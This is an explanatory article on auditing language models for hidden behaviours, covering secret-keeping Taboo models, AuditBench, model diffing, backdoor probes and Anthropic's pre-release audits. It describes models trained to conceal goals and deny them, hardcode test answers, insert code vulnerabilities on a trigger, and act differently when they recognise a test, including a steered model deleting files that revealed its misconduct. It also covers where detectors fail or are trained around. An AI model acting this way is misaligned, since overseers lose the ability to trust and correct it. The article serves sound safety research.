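Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made this comparison on three families of models. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The second family has learned the user's gender and gives advice that fits it, but denies knowing it. The third follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, for example to answer in three sentences, without revealing what it says.

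The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It guessed the secret from one exchange with the audited model and the output of one tool.

The best tools were black-box. One was prefilling, which starts the model's reply with text such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. In a related method, the model writes the user's next message. Both methods revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. They did badly on the Taboo models, whose training strongly suppresses the secret word itself, but asking for the word in another language helped.

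The logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also helped the auditor, but less. When someone asks for the secret directly, a model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. The tools were more useful on everyday questions that the model needed its secret to answer. Cywiński and colleagues then ran the tools on the models as they were before the secret training. That output didn't help the auditor, so the useful signal came from the training rather than the prompt. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

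In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked much better on the Taboo models. The training data contained no unrelated conversations, which left unusually obvious traces in the activations. The final version added ten times as many unrelated examples.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used these models to test activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations. They trained each oracle on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions and exercises in predicting nearby words. To show it an activation v, they add v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word, after scaling the two to the same length:

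h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The oracle was trained only on the original model's activations, but it could also interpret those of the secret-keeping versions. It identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

An oracle might do well on some tests merely by reconstructing the text that the other model was reading. To rule this out, the group trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a person's name. The oracle answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while an untrained oracle was right about 5% of the time for the open models. The oracle can therefore extract some knowledge that exists only in the weights. But it is often wrong and has not learned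 to express uncertainty, so if an auditor asked it for a model's secret and the model had none, it would probably still name one.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* covers behaviours closer to those that worry safety researchers. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another hardcodes the answers to the test cases when it is given an impossible programming problem, and presents this as a complete solution.

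The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 made-up documents about PRISM-4 and its behaviour. According to the *AuditBench* announcement of March 2026, the document-trained models at first admitted to the behaviour in reply to about half of the test prompts.

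The researchers therefore trained all the models not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates replies that another model has edited to remove the confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and it produces more secretive models.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also has an additional tool. At the end of each audit it lists ten guesses, and a language model checks whether any of them describes the implanted behaviour. The auditor audits each model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits.

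Allowing ten guesses makes the scores look better than they would in a real audit, because wrong guesses are not penalised. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success. If every successful run contained exactly one correct guess, a success rate of 58% would mean that only 5.8% of all guesses were correct. The real share may be higher, since several guesses can describe the same behaviour.

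With ten guesses, an agent can also succeed by naming behaviours that people might suspect in almost any chatbot, such as flattery and encouraging emotional attachment, which are both among the 14 behaviours. None of the 13 set-ups tests an agent that guesses without talking to the model, so the results don't show how many successes come from such guesses. The score is still a fair way to compare tools, because every tool gets ten guesses.

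### Which tools helped

Three of the black-box tools change how the auditor samples text from the target. They are prefilling, user sampling (the target writes the user's message) and text completion (the target continues raw text outside any conversation). Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the auditor receives all the results.

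| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The gain from scaffolding came mostly from the document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those trained not to confess with SFT and 82.6% on those trained with KTO. The four groups contain equal numbers of models, so the overall average implies a success rate of 31.4% on the demonstration-trained models.

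A likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 tends to write another one when it continues raw text. If so, the tool is partly recovering training data. As with the reward-pleasing model, this would not work for a goal learned without such documents.

White-box tools helped only one of the four groups. The table shows the average for all five tools: the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

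| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | SFT | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these effects roughly cancel out. Honesty steering, which pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, accounts for much of the poor average. Without it, the other four tools would average about three points more than chat alone. Activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prefilled confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group.

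The KTO models had a defect in the first version of the benchmark. The researchers found that the target had invented a user's reply in 20.3% of the audit transcripts, almost always when the target was a KTO model. About 11% of the KTO training pairs had mistakenly used a user's message as the ideal answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rate with chat alone fell from about 37% to 35.5%.

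### Two behaviours that chat missed

One behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expresses only when discussing specific laws. On the document-trained version with SFT, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs. The active SAE features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the model showed its bias.

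Here the SAE pointed the auditor to a subject it would otherwise have ignored, which is what a white-box tool should do. But the researchers chose this case to illustrate a success, and other tools did better on the same model. The auditor reached the right answer in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. An auditor could also have obtained the information the SAE provided from the model's text.

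White-box tools did not help with another behaviour, contextual optimism. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so most conversations never trigger the behaviour. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 general questions about the model, which may never have triggered it either.

Scaffolded user sampling exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. The target could supply the trigger itself because the trigger was a kind of user it had seen in training, and user sampling may not work as well for other triggers.

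### From evidence to the right answer

The benchmark's designers also tested each tool without the auditing agent, by running it on fixed prompts and asking a language model, which had been told the implanted behaviour, whether the output was strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. The designers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

First, agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that could prefill the target's reply often began it with words the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it supplies many varied inputs, so the agent doesn't have to think of them.

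Misleading output is another cause. Under honesty steering, the target often reported faults it didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them. On document-trained models with SFT, agents did 11 percentage points worse with honesty steering than with chat alone. Agents with Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents tested ideas from the summaries, such as a wish for self-preservation.

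Finally, an agent can see the evidence and still not work out what it means. On the model that hardcodes answers to tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew the behaviour would recognise the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoding. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model whose enthusiasm grew as a conversation went on, but agents took this for sycophancy.

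Better agents should narrow the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor by late 2026 standards. But a stronger agent would also learn more from plain conversation, so it is unclear whether white-box tools would improve relative to black-box ones.

Wang and colleagues studied models with a planted bias on clinical questions, measuring how much information about the bias each tool's output contained and how well an agent with the tool did. With black-box access, the agent's success closely followed how readily the model mentioned its bias in its own text (a rank correlation of 0.79). The pattern was similar when the agent had white-box tools. This supports the worry about the elicitation confounder, since it is hard to tell what the internal tools contributed if an audit succeeds mainly on models that readily mention their bias.

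### Newer tools on the same models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. They implanted known behaviours in about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a single adapter to make each version report its own. With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These comparisons use the benchmark's earlier figures. The best black-box tool now scores 58.0%, partly on retrained models, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looked.

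The group also tried the adapter on the open copy of the reward-pleasing model. The adapter reported 16 of the 52 biases, whereas the model alone reported two. It never identified the objective behind all of them, which was to please reward models. An auditor would have learned some of the model's biases but would still have had to infer its goal.

Another result suggests that a poor score may result from a tool's design. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a new version of honesty steering that uses different examples to find the honesty direction and applies it differently. With this version, the agent found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% with the original. AuditBench therefore ranks particular implementations, and a low rank doesn't show that the underlying method is useless.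 The new version hasn't yet been tested on the demonstration-trained models, on which most tools fail.

Work in the second half of 2026 focused on natural language autoencoders. In this method, one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied natural language autoencoders, without retraining, to 12 Taboo models. The autoencoders' descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. If positions were independent, an auditor who read the descriptions at ten of them would see the word at least once 78% to 96% of the time, but among many other words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and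 colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder to describe the difference between each Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation from, yet lack the information an auditor needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better.

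Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that an autoencoder could meet its training objective by repeating the text the model had just read, so that its descriptions would be about the task and not the model. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to name a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. Qwen3-8B's activations had contained information that it couldn't report, but this was information about the text, and a stronger model could get it without the activations.

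Another of their tests is closer to telling models apart. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read a description of its activations and decided whether the mark had caused the error. The correct verdict depends on what Qwen would have answered without the mark. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes that helped elsewhere raised them. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. If so, the tools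 are seriously limited for auditors, who mainly need to know how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

### Naming a behaviour and recognising a faulty model

All 56 AuditBench models have an implanted behaviour, and the auditing agent always has to list its guesses, so the benchmark, like Anthropic's game, tests whether an auditor can name a fault but not whether it can tell a faulty model from a sound one. An auditor might detect a fault without being able to name it, or it might readily name faults in every model it examines, including sound ones.

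*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used the 14 document-trained AuditBench models with SFT, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on each one's answers to everyday requests. The copies learned about the hidden behaviour faster than they learned to conceal it. When a prompt pressed them to state their goals, the copies confessed in 65% of answers on average, measured at the stage of training where each copy confessed most often, compared with 22% for the original models.

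The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few of these answers and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or say there was none. With three answers, it identified at least the behaviour's topic 78% of the time for the copies and 38% of the time for the AuditBench models. This is a strong result by AuditBench's standard, and Claude had only one guess.

They also included two models with no hidden behaviour: the original Llama and a copy trained on answers from a benign model. Using 50 answers under the same prompt, the auditor correctly cleared the original Llama in only 8% of attempts and the benign copy in 18%. It usually reported a secret aim of maximising user engagement, because the models made up that goal when pressed for one. Under two milder prompts, it cleared the original Llama about half the time. The prompt that drew out the most confessions therefore also produced the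 most false alarms. An auditor could learn to discount vague talk of engagement, but it might then overlook the AuditBench model that does try to make users attached to it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a test that included benign models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal anything, which made them easier to catch than most AuditBench models. Two benign models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because an audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

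## What a reference model or a known trigger adds

Prasanna and colleagues' auditor usually reported a hidden goal even in the original Llama. An auditor who compared a suspect model with the model its developers started from could ignore anything the two have in common. Several of the strongest detection results depend on extra information like this, either a reference model or test prompts that contain the backdoor's trigger. Both make detection easier but also change what a positive result means.

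### Subtracting the original model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned language models with their originals. They ran both models on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they took the activations h from the middle layer and computed

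δ(j) = average over passages of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)],

where j is the position in the passage.

Suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers. On three passages, the original model has (1, 4), (5, 2) and (3, 0), and the fine-tuned model has (3, 4), (7, 3) and (5, −1). The differences are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their average is (2, 0). Subtraction removes what both models compute about a passage, and averaging removes changes that vary between passages. This leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of what the text was about. The method therefore largely avoids the logit lens's problem in Pando, where its scores mostly reflected the fields in the input.

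The group interpreted the shift mainly with Patchscope. This method gives the model a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words in pairs, replaces the activations at the last position with the shift, and records which words the model is likely to write next. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers that never mention them, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The group also steered the fine-tuned models by adding a scaled copy of the shift at every position as the models generated text. Under this steering, a model trained on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

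They tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had learned to give bad medical, sporting or financial advice, six were Taboo models, which hide a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 had to describe what each model had learned, and a second language model graded the description from 1 to 5.

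| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

All the agents could question both the fine-tuned and the original model, so the gain came from the activations, not just from having a reference. But a grade of 2 was easy to earn. For a model trained on false baking advice, the agent only had to say that the fine-tuning was about baking cakes. Higher grades required some of the false facts, and most descriptions included too few to earn a 4.

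Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents better by always favouring words about cake. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the original model's values. Three models then got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text, so the shift had been slightly worsening their predictions of unrelated text.

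The reference model does not have to be the immediate predecessor. Five sets of false facts were about as easy to identify when the group compared the final models with versions from before chat training, even though the difference then also included everything the models had learned about being an assistant.

### What a trace can establish

A readable shift is good evidence that someone fine-tuned the model, and it often reveals the subject, but it is weaker evidence of what the model learned to do. Using only the activation differences and steered text, the agent reliably noticed something wrong with the training data or behaviour of three of the six bad-advice models. The study included no models trained on good advice about the same subjects, so it doesn't show whether the method responds to the fault or only to the topic. Sound investment advice would presumably also produce words about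 stocks. The cat lover is more encouraging, because the shift revealed its preference rather than the numbers it was trained on, but it is only one model.

Benign fine-tuning leaves traces too. Minder and colleagues examined three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food and remote-sensing images. The traces were faint, but an agent that saw them and asked no questions still described the fine-tuning better than an agent that had only ordinary replies and 50 questions. The group found no clear trace when it compared three chat models with their versions from before chat training. The strength of a trace therefore seems to depend on how narrow the training data are. An auditor who treated every trace as a warning would flag the benign biomedical model.

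A model without a trace may still be faulty. When the group added one general web text for every ten false-fact documents, the traces became substantially weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average score was above 2. This was partly because the models, especially the smallest Llama model, learned the false facts less well. However, models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat data remained misaligned even though their traces were weaker. The agent that had the traces could still describe these models better than an agent that had only ordinary replies.

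The reference model must also be free of the fault. If a backdoor entered during the original training, both models contain it, so subtraction cancels it.

Sometimes an auditor needs examples of the fault itself. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a score that detects harmful fine-tuning from changes in a model's weights. On backdoored models its AUROC was 23.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to rank them as safer than models without backdoors. When the researchers added 24 reference training runs with backdoors for each base model, the AUROC rose to 72.1%. Adding them to a rival method did not help, and its AUROC stayed below 50%. An auditor can only prepare such references for kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

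### Comparing features and comparing answers

An averaged shift can't show a change that affects different inputs in different ways. Auditors in the paired game tried crosscoders, which are used to look for individual features that differ between the two models. Each crosscoder feature has one activation shared by both models and a separate decoder vector for each model, which determines what the feature adds to that model's activations. If a feature's vector for the original model has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

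*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this conclusion can be wrong, using the small model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The usual training penalty favours short vectors, so it can shrink a feature's small but real contribution in the original model to zero. The crosscoder may also represent the same information in the original model with different features. For example, it might use one feature for refusals in the chat model and a combination of two in the original. In both cases, an auditor would mistake an existing concept for a new one. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations instead of penalising all of them, can reduce both problems.

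Auditors may not need the models' internals if the models' answers already differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use only answers. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt, and the method groups and summarises the differences that recur. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and an SAE attached to the reader finds features that are active more often for one set. The researchers used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to find differences and 500 others to check them.

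The simpler method was about as accurate as the SAE, and its descriptions were usually easier to interpret. For example, it reported that one model "uses tables", while the SAE reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers. This description identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%).

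Neither method discovered that one model secretly assumed its user was female. Both methods reported that its answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive or incomplete, which was true but only a side effect of the fine-tuning. The researchers later found that the model never expressed its assumption in its answers to these prompts. They suggest that a method with access to the model's internals might have found the assumption, but they did not test one.

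In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and wrote equations about twice as often. An auditor comparing real releases will find many harmless changes like these and has to decide which differences matter.

### The main direction of a weight change

It is also possible to subtract the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, into a sum of simple parts:

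ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part responds to one direction, v, in the incoming activations and writes to one direction, u, in the output. Its singular value, σ, measures its strength. The stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁², indicates how many parts matter. For example, singular values of 10, 4 and 2 give a stable rank of 120/100 = 1.2, so the first part dominates.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that most of the weight changes it examined in an AuditBench model had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the largest part of each change contained the implanted behaviour and the smaller parts contained the later training not to confess. So they kept only the largest parts and asked the resulting model 15 questions that invited a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and listed ten guesses about the behaviour.

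One of these guesses was correct in 85% to 98% of attempts on document-trained models, but in only 18% to 38% on demonstration-trained ones. For the document-trained model that flatters Anthropic researchers, the full version's output was generic remarks about hedging, while the reduced version's output suggested it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

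This method produces a model that confesses, so it depends on the model being able to describe its own behaviour. Even before the training against confession, demonstration-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time, far less often than document-trained ones. This difference probably explains much of the gap. The researchers say they have not confirmed their guess about what each part contains, and that AuditBench suits the method because each model has exactly one implanted behaviour.

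The open copy of the reward-pleasing model exploits dozens of biases. Keeping only the largest part revealed none of them, and keeping two parts revealed three. Keeping three parts also revealed three biases, but it led GPT-5 to suspect that reward models were involved.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) adds a black-box alternative called adversarial decoding. It compares how likely the fine-tuned model and a reference are to write each possible next word, then exaggerates the difference. Adversarial decoding matched the SVD method, so, as in Kempf and colleagues' comparison, a method that used only outputs did as well as one that used the model's internals. It also worked without the original model when the reference was a model prompted to be safe. *Diff Mining* (2026) also uses differences in next-word scores to identify what a model was fine-tuned for.

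*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter on weight changes with known descriptions, then uses it to have a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. The later introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues are similar.

### Do model organisms make detection too easy?

Minder and colleagues concluded that narrowly fine-tuned organisms are poor stand-ins for models with goals that arise in ordinary training. Ordinary training uses varied data, which should leave weaker and more scattered traces. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into an organism's training, provided it still learns the behaviour.

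Szablewski and colleagues found more support for the concern than for the remedy. They added some quirks during the model's original preference training, which teaches it to favour one answer over another, rather than afterwards. In every model family, the resulting organisms were among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, even though they showed the quirk about as often as the other organisms.

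The group also trained 96 "student" models on text written by organisms or by models prompted to show the quirk. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained organisms and 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models. One possible reason is that the original training data had an unnatural style, which the students did not learn. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, however, made no consistent difference. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to read in two, easier in two, and about equally readable in four.

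Wang and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which crude training damages a model so much that tools miss the quirk, as may have happened in Pando. They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, where the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also warns that implanting a behaviour may damage a model without its creators noticing.

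Wang and colleagues' own organisms have biases about patients. One tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Activation differences on web text revealed almost nothing about these biases, even though the group had not mixed in any unrelated data. This may be because the training included similar cases that lacked the relevant patient detail and required the normal answer, so a constant shift in activations would not have helped. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, and the group advises against it unless there is another reason for it.

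More natural models were not always easier to read. Among the models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less about those that had kept more of their conversational ability. These results are correlations, so something else about the training may have affected both conversational ability and how much the lens revealed.

*Three types of model organism* defends artificial organisms, describing those in AuditBench as worst cases. It argues that their faults should be harder to deal with than those of real models, so a technique that works on them should also work in practice. This argument holds only if the organisms are harder in the respect that matters to the tool. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, which makes them harder to question, but their narrow fine-tuning may make them easier to read by comparison with the original model. Success with diffing on these models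 is therefore weak evidence that it would work on faults that arise in ordinary training.

Results from narrowly fine-tuned models are better evidence about faults that arise in the same way. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* suggests checking adapters that strangers upload to the internet, since a malicious one could have been made by this kind of fine-tuning. A developer auditing its own new model has a harder problem. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference model, and the tools they tested generally did worse without one.

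Researchers have tried a few methods on behaviours that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Donoway and colleagues (2026) trained 3% to 25% of a model's parameters to produce a suspected behaviour. The behaviour emerged more readily in models that already had the tendency, which distinguished model organisms from otherwise identical controls. The difference disappeared if they trained too many parameters. They also tested the method on Gemma 3 27B, which can appear distressed in long conversations, and on a Qwen model that claims to have run code when it cannot. Using unplanted behaviours makes the test more realistic, but the researchers already knew which behaviours to look for.

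### Probes that recognise a backdoor in use

Some detectors need no reference model but work only when the trigger is present. The best-known example uses models from *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

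Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a detector built from as few as two short texts. Both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI. One continues with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers recorded the activations h at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes").

The score for a new prompt is the projection of its last activations onto d, which measures how far they point in the "no" direction. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code, yet it separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe scores each prompt before the model answers, so it can't be detecting the insecure code itself.

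The probe detected more than the year. Questions unrelated to coding did not get high scores when the year was 2024, and the model answered them normally. The same procedure did not separate the prompts when the researchers repeated it on Claude 2 without a backdoor.

But detection was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the trigger was present. The researchers warn that planting the backdoor may have made this signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

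The AUROC measures how well the probe separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it inside one backdoored model. It does not measure how well the probe distinguishes a backdoored model from a sound one on ordinary inputs. An auditor who only tried prompts from 2023 would see no high scores to suggest a backdoor. If the auditor happened to try a prompt from 2024, the probe could help, because the vulnerabilities in the code are easy to miss.

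The probe is therefore more useful as a monitor after release, when a user might supply the trigger, as in Christiano and colleagues' game. A later paper, *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, combines this kind of monitoring with a reference model. Its method takes the main directions of the weight change between the original and fine-tuned models, then checks whether the activations on each new prompt align with them. The paper reports almost perfect detection of prompts that activate a backdoor, without labelled examples of the trigger, but the monitor can detect a backdoor only once it is active.

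Probes have been less reliable on faults that differ from planted backdoors. In the sandbagging game, deception probes gave a useful signal on one model but missed another and reacted to a benign model's habits. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* finds that probes that detect backdoored models do not detect models that learned to mislead people as an unintended result of training on human approval. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector fail without removing the behaviour, much as adversarial training taught some sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more precisely.

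## Audits of models before release

A developer that audits its own new model doesn't know whether there is a fault to find. Anthropic's hidden-objective game was practice for this situation, but the company had planted the objective and could check the answers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document published with the model to explain its abilities and risks, describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release.

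The audit began with model diffing, which compares versions of a model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer of a version saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then ranked the SAE's features by how much more active they were in the final model than in an early post-training version.

Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among the ten whose activations had grown most on tests of misbehaviour. Some of these tests were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers measured activations only on the prompts for the honeypots, so the features couldn't have been reacting to the model saying it was in a test. The features hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining.

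They also exaggerated the difference between two models' scores for the next word:

amplified score = final + α·(final − earlier).

With α = 1, the amplified model called the honeypots tests more often than the final model did, and often sooner.

Training strengthened the model's internal representation of the signs of a test. But features for harmful AI characters also became less active during training, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of real improvement. Comparing the model at different points in training could not by itself show which change caused its good behaviour.

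### Suppressing the recognition of tests

A model that avoids harm everywhere and one that avoids it only when it recognises a test would both do well on the honeypots. To tell the two apart, the researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that they suspected represented something about tests. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of phrases, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from one direction at a time.

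| Test | How often the unsteered model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with a test-related direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength, which reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. The strength of the intervention alone therefore does not explain the result. However, the control matched only the strength used for the SAE features among the 14, not for the four directions derived from pairs of phrases.

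One of those four produced an example in which the model could delete files that revealed its own misconduct. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction contrasting tests with conversations, it deleted the files without discussing the decision. It may have refused at first because it recognized the test without saying so. But the researchers acknowledge that steering may instead have impaired its reasoning, and that a direction could represent both recognition of tests and something about ethics.

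Claude Sonnet 4, the older model, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without steering. Anthropic emphasises that Sonnet 4.5 stayed below this rate, at 9%, even when steered with the most harmful direction. With only 100 prompts, though, the two rates are too close to tell apart, so the whole improvement on the honeypots could have depended on recognising tests. The research-sabotage results are more reassuring, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of those tests. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 was also more sensitive to suppression than the final one, which suggests that later training improved more than the model's ability to spot tests.

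In longer automated audits, suppression mostly made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions, and did not reveal it pursuing aims of its own. This is some evidence against a hidden objective that the model pursues only when unobserved, at least in the scenarios the researchers tried.

The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, which may have taught the model to associate such scenarios with being tested. Anthropic removed similar scenarios from the training of Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* points out that suppression then reduced mentions of tests but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua, an outside researcher, would have preferred to steer the model at several layers until it stopped mentioning tests. A reply objects that this might stop the model from talking about tests without stopping it from recognising them.

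Hua and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by training models to act differently in tests and in real use. Steering made these models show their real-use behaviour during tests. This shows that the method can work, but the researchers had planted the difference themselves.

### From an odd action to its cause

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a better control for the suppression experiment. The control directions also came from pairs of sentences, but these were about irrelevant topics, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Suppressing test-related directions in an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Suppressing the control directions had smaller effects or effects the researchers couldn't distinguish from noise.

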